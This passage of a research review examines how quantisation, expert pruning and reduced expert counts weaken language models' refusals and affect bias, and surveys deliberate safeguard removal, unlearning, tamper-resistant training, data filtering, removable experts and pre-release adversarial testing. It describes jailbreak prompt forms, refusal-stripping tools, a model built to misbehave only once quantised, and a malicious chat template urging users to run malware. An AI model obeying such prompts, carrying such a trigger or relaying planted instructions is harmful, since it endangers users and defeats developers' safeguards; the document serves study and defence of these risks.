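| **Qwen-2.5-7B**, original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |

Both compressed versions of Qwen-2.5-7B would have passed an English safety test, but GPTQ reduced the share of safe answers by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. Von Rad and colleagues found a similar pattern in general ability, with GPTQ lowering Llama-3.1-8B's multilingual score much more than its English score. Mostly English calibration text could explain both results.

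Not all of the answers that stopped being safe became harmful. The evaluation had a separate category for nonsense and unrelated text, so some of the decline in safe answers may come from the model no longer writing coherent Korean.

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods, which choose the scale for the activations while the model runs, are more stable than static ones, which fix it in advance. But the two dynamic methods they tested use 8 bits, while GPTQ and AWQ use 4. The one static 8-bit method was almost as stable as the dynamic ones in the two models where it worked, so the dynamic methods are probably more stable mainly because they use more bits.

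### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still change in ways that refusal tests don't measure. Ferrara's benchmark, QuantiBias, tests models in eight languages with open-ended requests that leave room for a stereotype. It also includes the usual short tests, such as multiple-choice questions where the unbiased answer is that the text doesn't give enough information.

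The short tests hardly changed as Qwen3.6-27B got smaller. It avoided the biased choice about 97% of the time at every compressed size. The result for open-ended answers depends on the judge:

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Answers with a stereotype, small Alibaba judge | Answers with a stereotype, independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 2-bit | 5.3% | 26.7% |
| 1-bit | 7.8% | 26.6% |

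The abstract summarises the right-hand column as a rise from about 24% to 27%. The set has 320 requests, so if the judge scored all of them for each version, the rise is about nine answers. With a sample that size, each percentage is uncertain by about five points either way. Ferrara describes the independent judge's results as roughly flat and calls the effect of compression provisional. The comparison starts at 4 bits, so these figures don't show whether quantising the 16-bit original made it more biased. In a wider set of five model families, no change between 8 and 2 bits was larger than the uncertainty.

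The first judge does show a clear rise, but it is a small model from the same family as the one it was judging, and its rates are far below the independent judge's. On a sample of 160 answers, two independent judges, from Anthropic and Google, agreed 85% of the time.

The study's firmer result is that a model that passed every short test still gave a stereotype in about a quarter of its open-ended answers, at all three sizes. Compression may not have caused this gap. Letting the model reason first roughly halved the rate of stereotypes for Qwen but made no difference for Gemma.

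Other research on bias also gives mixed results. Ferrara reports that Marcuzzi and colleagues (2026) found slightly more stereotyping in text from heavily quantised models, but less toxic language. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) studied whether the harm grows gradually or starts at a particular bit width. According to Ferrara, 3-bit quantisation in that study turned 6–21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers into stereotypical ones.

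In *Fairness is Not Silence* (2025), 4-bit AWQ improved one small Llama model's score on ambiguous questions but raised disability-related bias in Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini by more than 7 percentage points. According to the study, a model can appear fair because it guesses at random or avoids the question. Compression could therefore improve a model's bias score by making the model less capable.

### Pruned models

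There is less evidence about pruning, and much of it comes from dense models. Al Hakim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues that found quantisation generally safer than pruning. *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* tested pruning, quantisation and distillation on Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models, and found that the effect on bias depended strongly on the model.

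The tests of expert pruning described earlier mostly measured coding, mathematics and knowledge. Safety tests on some of the pruned models would also be hard to interpret. Goel and colleagues, for instance, briefly retrained every model they pruned with MAESTRO, so a refusal test on those models would measure the combined effect of pruning and retraining.

Expert pruning could well damage refusals more than quantisation. REAP scores experts by how much they contribute on the calibration text. If that text is all code, an expert that matters mainly when the model refuses a request may score low or never run, and REAP would delete it. This is a prediction from how the method works, and it needs to be tested on each pruned model. Pruning can also remove dangerous knowledge, as in Hyeon and Do's tests, so a pruned model could refuse less but also give less useful answers to harmful requests.

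### Running fewer experts

A company can also speed up an MoE model without changing its weights by lowering k, the number of experts that run for each token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, whose speed measurements appear in an earlier section, also tested how refusals change when the model runs about two thirds of the usual number of experts.

Nine models received 472 harmful requests from two public test sets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Each request appeared in three forms: on its own, with instructions not to refuse or apologise, and with instructions to begin the answer with particular words. The last two forms are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the answers. Testing one model takes minutes on a workstation graphics card.

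The table shows the results for seven of the models when the prompt told them not to refuse:

| Model | Renormalises gate weights | Harmful compliance, all experts | Change with about two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 46.6% | +18.4 points |
| OLMoE | No | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Yes | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 6.6% | −0.6 |
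| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight | Yes | 86.9% | −5.3 |

Refusals weakened significantly in the first three models, while Qwen3-30B-A3B and Moonlight became safer. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Qwen1.5-MoE's rate didn't change on plain requests, so a safety test without jailbreaks could have missed it too.

Two human annotators, who didn't know which version had written each answer, confirmed the largest effect. In their ratings, clearly harmful answers rose by 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, or 17.0 points when they included partial ones. Clearly harmful answers rose by only 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which could be chance.

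The three affected models are the only ones in the table that don't renormalise their gate weights, so removing experts also lowers their total gate weight. In separate tests, lowering the total without removing any experts raised harmful compliance in all three models. Removing experts while keeping the total the same raised it only in Qwen1.5-MoE, so the lost gate weight seems to be the main cause in the other two. Two more models without renormalisation, added later, also became less safe, but only when more experts were removed.

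Cutting more experts increased harmful compliance further. With half the experts, OLMoE's rate rose by 36 points. How the software chooses experts also matters. Keeping the highest-ranked experts until their combined weight reaches a threshold raised Qwen1.5-MoE's rate by 30.1 points, while skipping experts whose weight is small compared with the top expert's caused no significant rise.

### SafeStart

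Most of the change happened at the start of the answer. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE answers that turned harmful, 92 differed from the original model's answer at the first token. The researchers then used fewer experts only for the prompt and first token, and the full number for the rest. This produced 91% of the rise in harmful answers in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE.

The researchers' remedy, SafeStart, runs all the experts while the model processes the prompt and generates the first eight tokens, then switches to the smaller number. Most tokens come after the eighth, so SafeStart keeps at least 85% of the gain in generation speed for batches of 8 or 32 users. The table shows the change in harmful compliance when the prompt tells the model not to refuse. The researchers fixed every setting before they tested the 889 additional requests.

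| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original 472 requests** | | | |
| Fewer experts throughout | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| SafeStart | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| **889 additional requests** | | | |
| Fewer experts throughout | +21.4 | +5.8 | +10.3 |
| SafeStart | +0.6 | +2.6 | +0.8 |

Tests on the additional requests ruled out a rise of 3 points or more for Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE, but not for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where SafeStart removed only 56% of the increase. Across the three models, protecting one token removed 81% of the increase, and protecting eight removed 90%. Protecting 32 tokens reduced the share of the speed gain that was retained to about 80%.

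SafeStart also worked with half the experts. Generation was 38–44% faster than with all of them, and harmful compliance on the additional requests rose by at most 3.9 points, compared with 13.2 to 36.9 without SafeStart. The speed gain was smaller under more realistic traffic, with requests arriving at random times. In that setting, SafeStart kept 60–65% of the speed improvement for Qwen1.5-MoE, though part of the difference arose because the version without SafeStart wrote shorter answers.

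SafeStart protects less well when a jailbreak moves the decision to refuse or comply past the eighth token. When the prompt dictated the opening words, Ling-lite's harmful compliance rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart, compared with 6.8 points without it. The researchers didn't test attackers who know about SafeStart and design prompts against it. Their largest model has 57 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a model the size of Kimi K3.

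### Why refusals change when other scores don't

One explanation is that the first few tokens determine whether a model refuses. A model usually goes on to refuse after "I can't help" and to answer after "Step 1". Accuracy tests average over many tokens and questions, so a change in one early token barely affects the score.

SafeStart provides strong evidence for this because it changed the opening and observed the effect. It also examined the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal numbers linked to refusing. Using fewer experts moved the numbers for the last prompt token along this direction, towards their usual values for harmless requests. Moving them back removed 97% of the increase at the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. But the first token did not explain the increase in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, one of the two models added later.

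It is less clear that quantisation weakens refusals in the same way. Kadadekar found that changes in models' certainty about the first token did not distinguish dangerous versions from harmless ones. The refusal direction also stayed almost the same in every quantised version he checked. That doesn't rule out the explanation, because he measured whether the direction had changed, while Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured how far a prompt had moved along it.

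Another possibility is that refusals depend on a small part of the network, so damage there has a large effect. This is well supported for MoE models, where researchers can remove refusals by switching off a few chosen experts (see the next section). In quantised dense models, Kadadekar found that neurons linked to safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others. However, the difference was similar in dangerous and harmless versions, so it can't explain why only some models lost their refusals.

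The calibration text may also be a cause. If that text is web pages or code, the software chooses the rounding without measuring its effect on how the model responds to harmful requests. This explanation is consistent with the larger losses in Korean and Arabic, but testing it directly would require changing only the calibration text and then measuring refusals.

The closest evidence comes from *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested methods that fine-tune a model while compressing it. After one such method, Llama-2-7B had a harmful compliance rate of 18.5% when the training data was ordinary conversations and above 75% when it was made from harmful requests. The choice of data can therefore matter a lot, but fine-tuning changes a model much more than calibration does. AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, also raised harmful compliance in the paper's tests.

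### Protecting and restoring refusals

Al Hakim and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by keeping the most important weights for safety and fairness at 16 bits. They measured how sensitive the model's errors were to each weight, once on harmful requests and once on ordinary text, and calculated

safety score = sensitivity on harmful requests − β × sensitivity on ordinary text

Here β sets how much the ordinary text counts. They calculated a similar score for fairness and added the two. The software kept the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits and compressed the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

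| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |

The compressed Llama's score in Korean is more than four times the original's. Preserving weights can't explain this, because the original model has all of them at full precision. Rounding the weights that matter most for ordinary text may have made the model refuse more often in general. If so, it would also refuse harmless requests more often, but these tests don't measure that.

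The method also loses most of the memory saving. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so the file would be only 30% smaller than the original, compared with 75% for plain 4-bit weights. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, that version still answered fewer harmful requests than the original, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

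Chen and colleagues instead repair the model after compression with a safety patch called Q-resafe, which identifies the weights that matter most for safety and retrains them on pairs of better and worse answers. Al Hakim and colleagues compared Q-resafe's way of choosing weights with their own on Llama-3.1-8B. At every share of protected weights they tried, Q-resafe's choice gave lower harmful compliance on one test, and their own choice gave lower harmful compliance on the other. They didn't run Q-resafe's retraining step, so the comparison doesn't show how well the full patch works.

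## Deliberate removal of safeguards, and defences that survive modification

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals on purpose, and this now takes little money or skill. The NPR article *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one common technique in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The figure excludes models altered in other ways, which are less common on the site according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. The 6,000 listings probably include many versions of the same few popular models.

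The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested some of these models in the same month. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which reprints the Financial Times' text, reports that the models answered requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The Financial Times also removed the refusals from a Meta model itself, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. These tests show that the models answer dangerous requests, but the answers may be wrong.

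The developer of one removal tool told the newspaper that, by his own figures, people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

In a mixture of experts, refusals can depend on a few components, so even a small change may remove them.

### What compression adds

A model without refusals can only draw on the knowledge already in its weights. Compression adds no harmful knowledge and may remove some, but it lets more people run the model, with or without its refusals. Once one person has removed the refusals from the full-size model, others can compress the result and publish it in all the usual sizes.

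Someone can also prepare a model to behave well at full precision but differently once another person quantises it. Testing the original files would not reveal this.

Nobody knows how most people use these models, because the models run on private computers and send nothing to the developer. The evidence WXXI News reports is anecdotal. Several accounts on X said they had made pornography with altered models, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a tool for removing safeguards to someone planning scam calls.

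### Legitimate uses and objections

Less restricted models also have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE says police could use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Someone testing their own network may need to ask the same questions as an attacker, and a model that refuses the attacker will often refuse the tester too.

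The toolmaker compares AI models to search engines, which people can use for good or ill. He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power permanently.

Hunter worries more about the tone of altered models' answers than about the information in them. Some of these models respond to a violent plan with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further towards carrying it out. The toolmaker's comparison with a search engine is incomplete because a search engine doesn't encourage the user.

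The examples from security research and policing support giving some people access to less restricted models. These uses don't require public downloads, since a developer could supply a special version to users it has checked. But that would leave the choice with the companies, which the toolmaker objects to.

Because people can remove refusals so easily, much of the research on defences tries to limit what the model knows instead.

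### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the usual goal as minimising

forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss penalises the model for reproducing the unwanted material, the retain loss penalises it for getting worse at everything else, and α sets the balance between them.

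Zhang and colleagues tested six versions of this approach on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The versions that included a retain loss left the models with an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83% after 4-bit quantisation. In one case the figure rose from 13% to about 89%. Quantisation to 8 bits did not have this effect.

This happens because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. To avoid damaging the model, it adjusts them in steps typically at most a thirtieth of the size used to originally train a model such as Llama 3 8B. Each weight therefore usually rounds to the same stored number before and after unlearning.

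The block of four weights in the section on quantisation shows how rounding can erase the effect of unlearning. Its 4-bit scale was 0.071, and the weight 0.12 became 2 × 0.071 = 0.143. If unlearning moves that weight to 0.1201, it still rounds to 0.143, so the change disappears. For weights spread evenly between the storable values, a shift of 0.0001 changes the rounded result in only 0.0001 ÷ 0.071, or about 0.14%, of cases. At 8 bits the scale is 0.50 ÷ 127, or about 0.004, and the share rises to 2.5%, roughly 18 times as high.

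*QUAIL* (2026) reports measurements that fit this explanation. After unlearning with standard methods, more than 99.9% of the weights had the same 4-bit value as before. The quantised model is therefore almost the same as a quantised copy of the original model, from which nothing had been removed.

Making larger changes is the obvious remedy, but these can damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps restricted to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This reduced the recovery, though the results depended heavily on the exact settings. Researchers have since proposed several other remedies:

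- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) puts all the changes into an adapter, which concentrates them enough to survive rounding. In tests on Llama-2-7B, this also preserved more of the model's usefulness at 4 bits, raising one score from 50.2 to 58.1.
- *KUDA* (2026) changes the model's internal representation of the unwanted knowledge. The model's ability to use hazardous knowledge stayed about as low at 4 and 8 bits as at 16, but it became somewhat less useful at 4 bits.
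- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the largest rise on four measures of memory was from 19.4 to 28.8 after 4-bit quantisation. The original model, also at 4 bits, scored 54.3 on that measure.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights where small shifts in any direction make little difference, so that rounding does not bring the knowledge back.

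In each case, the researchers tested their own methods, mostly on news and novels. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), which proposes another method, still found that models generally retained more of the unlearned material at 4 bits than at 8. The problem therefore seems smaller than in 2024 but not solved, and a developer who relies on unlearning needs to test the 4-bit files that people will download.

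Unlearning that survives quantisation may still be undone by retraining. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo the best unlearning and safety training within dozens of training steps, each a single update to the weights using a small batch of examples. Harmless training can have the same effect. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a widely used unlearning method called RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This lowered the model's score on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 83.2% to 44.1%. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences then raised the score to 78.3%.

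### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make removed knowledge slow to relearn. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. Another approach, called circuit breaking, changes the model's internal representations of harmful text so that they no longer resemble the originals, while keeping those of ordinary text the same.

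Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result in tests by other researchers is only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They suggest that one reason for the gap is that each method trains models against a narrow class of attacks, while an attacker can choose a different one. Methods that withstand more fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

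It is also unclear how much protection a defence adds by withstanding more fine-tuning steps, since even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text could be a bigger obstacle than the computing cost, but Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how big. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make an attack burdensome.

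### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several dense 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and differed mainly in whether the researchers had filtered the training text.

The full filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms common in research relevant to biological threats. If a document contained at least two, a small language model judged whether to remove it. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two and skipped the second stage, so the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of those used in the main stage of pretraining.

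The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, and about as well on everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than those protected by circuit breaking, and outperformed earlier methods by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

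The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, so a small organisation could run it. Filtering beat the alternatives, but a determined attacker might still succeed. The models were also small and not competitive with others of their size, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

Filtering is weak when the prompt supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models questions together with a summary of the scientific paper that contained the answer, the models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail these questions too, but no combination of defences worked once the models were fine-tuned and then given questions with the text supplied. The researchers point out that someone who can search for the papers could also read them without a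 model, which limits how much the model helps.

Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and the rest are useful science. A looser filter would keep more of that science but also let more dangerous text through.

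Results from a larger model are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After training that removed both models' refusals, they scored about the same on biology. This suggests that reducing the text on a subject, as opposed to removing nearly all of it, does little.

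Another objection comes from Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago, whose concern, quoted in the Irish Times, is that a model without dangerous knowledge may be "naive" and fail to notice when someone is using it for harm. This concern matters most for hosted models, since people who download the weights can remove the model's refusals anyway.

Before the most expensive stage of training begins, the developer has to decide whether to filter the training data, since filtering can't be applied to a finished model. But filtering should survive compression better than unlearning does, because rounding the weights can't restore knowledge they never contained.

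### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer that filters hazardous material out of the training data has no version of the model to offer researchers with a good reason to need that knowledge. A newer approach trains the model on all the data and confines the hazardous knowledge to parts that the developer can delete before release.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a small share of its weights for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched those weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

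They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of one trained normally:

| How the researchers removed biology | Tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved part | 92 million |

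Deleting the reserved part gave as much protection as the strict filter without discarding material on the related sciences. It was also less affected by labelling errors, because even unlabelled text about the reserved subject mostly changed the reserved part. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added small networks, called modules, beside each feed-forward network, so that the layer computes

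output = Σ m_i × E_i(input)

Here E_i is the main network or one of the modules, and m_i is 1 if E_i is on and 0 if it is off. This resembles a mixture of experts without a router. A person sets the switches for the whole model, rather than software setting them for each token.

One 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Switching off a module removed most of the model's knowledge of that subject, with results close to those of a model trained on filtered data. This required one training run instead of the five needed for filtering. The approach worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the performance gap between removed and retained subjects grew with model size.

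The retraining test was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues used about 0.5 million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 as many, and they expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover part of the knowledge.

### Adding removable experts to a finished model

Both of these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues developed one for existing mixtures of experts, called REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into new experts:

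1. In each layer, the software finds the eight experts that hazardous text uses most compared with ordinary text, and adds copies of them as new experts.
2. It continues training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and ordinary text only the old ones.
3. The same training teaches the routers to send hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text elsewhere.
4. The developer deletes the new experts and uses RMU to suppress what remains in the others.

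The table shows scores on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions without life-science material.

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Same, fine-tuned with the new experts back in place, then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
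| Same, fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

The abstract highlights the Qwen model's rise from 32.4% to 42.8%. That figure applies when a developer fine-tunes the complete model before release, so that the new experts absorb what the model relearns, and then deletes those experts. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have them, so their fine-tuning corresponds to the fifth row, where the Qwen model's score rises to 63.0% and the three models regain between half and two thirds of what they had lost.

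This is still much better than RMU alone, and the models regained only a little over a quarter of the loss for cybersecurity. But the fine-tuning was not an attack, and training on biology text would probably restore more. The method also relies on RMU for much of its effect, since deleting the experts lowered the Qwen model's score by only 20 points. Quantisation might partly undo RMU by the mechanism described earlier, although it can't restore the deleted experts.

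The method also removes some legitimate knowledge. The Qwen model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health questions accounted for 57–75% of the fall, although they make up 15% of the test.

### Testing the worst plausible version before release

None of these defences is certain to work, so a developer also needs to know what an attacker could achieve if the defences fail. Testing only whether the released model refuses harmful requests doesn't show this. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore made and tested its own harmful versions of the larger model.

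Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, using OpenAI's own training methods and giving the models access to a web browser. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

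In biology, the modified model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the two models performed about equally. Its hacking ability barely improved. Without hints, it failed every exercise in attacking a simulated network, mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early.

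OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the level it calls High, at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI didn't retrain the other models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss adds to what was already available.

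The study has several limits, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and an attacker could try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers' methods will also improve after the release. Comparing each new model with existing ones could miss the danger from a series of releases that each add little risk but together reach a dangerous level, so the researchers recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

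Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Their survey mostly covers models from 2025, so it doesn't show whether the developers of Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open did something similar. Google told the Financial Times that its open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations. According to The Irish Times, a person close to Meta said the company assesses its models' capabilities before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Neither statement makes clear whether the company retrains its models as an attacker would.

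The results for gpt-oss can't replace such tests. Kimi K3 is far more capable than the models OpenAI used for comparison in 2025, so removing its refusals could have more serious consequences. A test of the most dangerous version of K3 that attackers could plausibly make would also need to include the compressed files, since more attackers could run those than the original.

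## Who tests and answers for a modified model

Developers usually evaluate the model they trained, but many people run a version that someone else has compressed, cut or retrained. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that compressed versions are credited with evaluations that were run on the original model. He wants evaluators to record the precision and configuration of the model they tested, since laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations. He also wants compressed versions to be retested with open-ended requests in several languages.

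Some of the article's claims are weaker than this main argument. It ends by warning that a model can pass every test and still reach users "measurably more biased", but Ferrara's own independent judge found roughly the same rate of stereotypes at every compressed size. The article also claims that precision labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Unsloth's labels overstate it, since its "1-bit" MiniMax file uses 2.4 bits per weight. The article's range may instead describe total compression, because going from 16 bits to about 5 bits is a factor of about 3, and going from 16 bits to 1.13 bits is a factor of about 14. Kadadekar's results make a stronger case for retesting, because one small model lost more than half of its refusals at 4 bits while its text quality held up.

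Downloads concentrate on a few files, which their publishers could test even though no developer can test thousands of derivatives, most of which other people make after the release. Meta can test the two 4-bit versions of Muse Glimmer that it publishes, Unsloth can test its most popular files, and a hosting company can test the version it serves. A developer can also make and test the common 4-bit formats before release, since the tools are public. However, people who remove safeguards on purpose have no reason to run a safety test.

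### Checks that cost little

A short paired test of refusals and ordinary tasks would catch the worst accidents. Suppose 20 of 500 answers to harmful requests switch between refusing and complying when the model is modified. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the test can detect a net change of 10 answers, or 2 percentage points. Kadadekar's nine dangerous versions each lost at least 10 points.

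Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that such tests take only minutes for small models. In CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Adam Hadley, who runs the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, says his group's benchmark costs $500. It is unclear whether that covers one model or all of the more than 130 the group tested.

Testing a version of Kimi K3 costs more because the publisher has to rent servers to run both the modified model and the original. Moonshot could halve the work by publishing a list of the requests that the original refused, leaving out any harmful answers. However, someone could then train a model to refuse only the requests on the list.

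Publishers can also record how they made a file. A useful record would name the exact parent model, the compression method, the actual bits per weight, the number of experts kept and the calibration text. For example, runrunway noted that its calibration text was almost all English, so users can tell that its version of K3 may fail in Chinese.

The record should also cover the conversation template, the instructions that format each request for the model. A changed template can make a model dangerous even if its weights are unchanged. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that a security specialist named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five that contained malicious code or instructions. Those five had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

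In the case Düzgün studied most closely, attackers had attached malware to a model file and altered the template so that the model's output included instructions to run the malware. The model otherwise worked normally, and chatting with it infected the computer only if the user followed those instructions. Düzgün released a free program, GGUF Radar, that inspects files and templates without running the model and can produce a clean copy with the original weights.

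### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Customers of a hosted model can't inspect the file or settings behind it, so they can only compare its answers with a reference. Moonshot built a tool for this after users reported strange benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the problems came from wrong sampling settings, but the company also found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosts. It released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6, with six checks:

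| Check | What it involves | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with permitted and forbidden settings | Wrong sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, about five minutes | Broken image input |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images |
| AIME2025 | Competition mathematics with long answers | Software bugs and damage from quantisation |
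| K2VV ToolCall | Requests that may need an outside tool | Missing, unnecessary or malformed tool calls |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks | Faults that appear in agent work |

EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a pre-verification step that checks whether the host rejects any non-default value for settings Moonshot has fixed, such as the temperature. A host that silently accepts other values may give worse answers than Moonshot's own service.

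Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes an earlier verifier that the tool-call check grew out of. That verifier uses F1 to compare when Moonshot's service and another host call a tool. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool for 100 requests, and the other host does so for 90 of those and 10 others. The host matches 90% of Moonshot's calls, and 90% of its own calls are matches. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares, so it is also 90%.

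A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Outsiders can't repeat all of it, because Moonshot has not released the SWE-Bench part. The company plans to publish a table of hosts' results, and gives hosts early access to new models so they can find errors before customers do.

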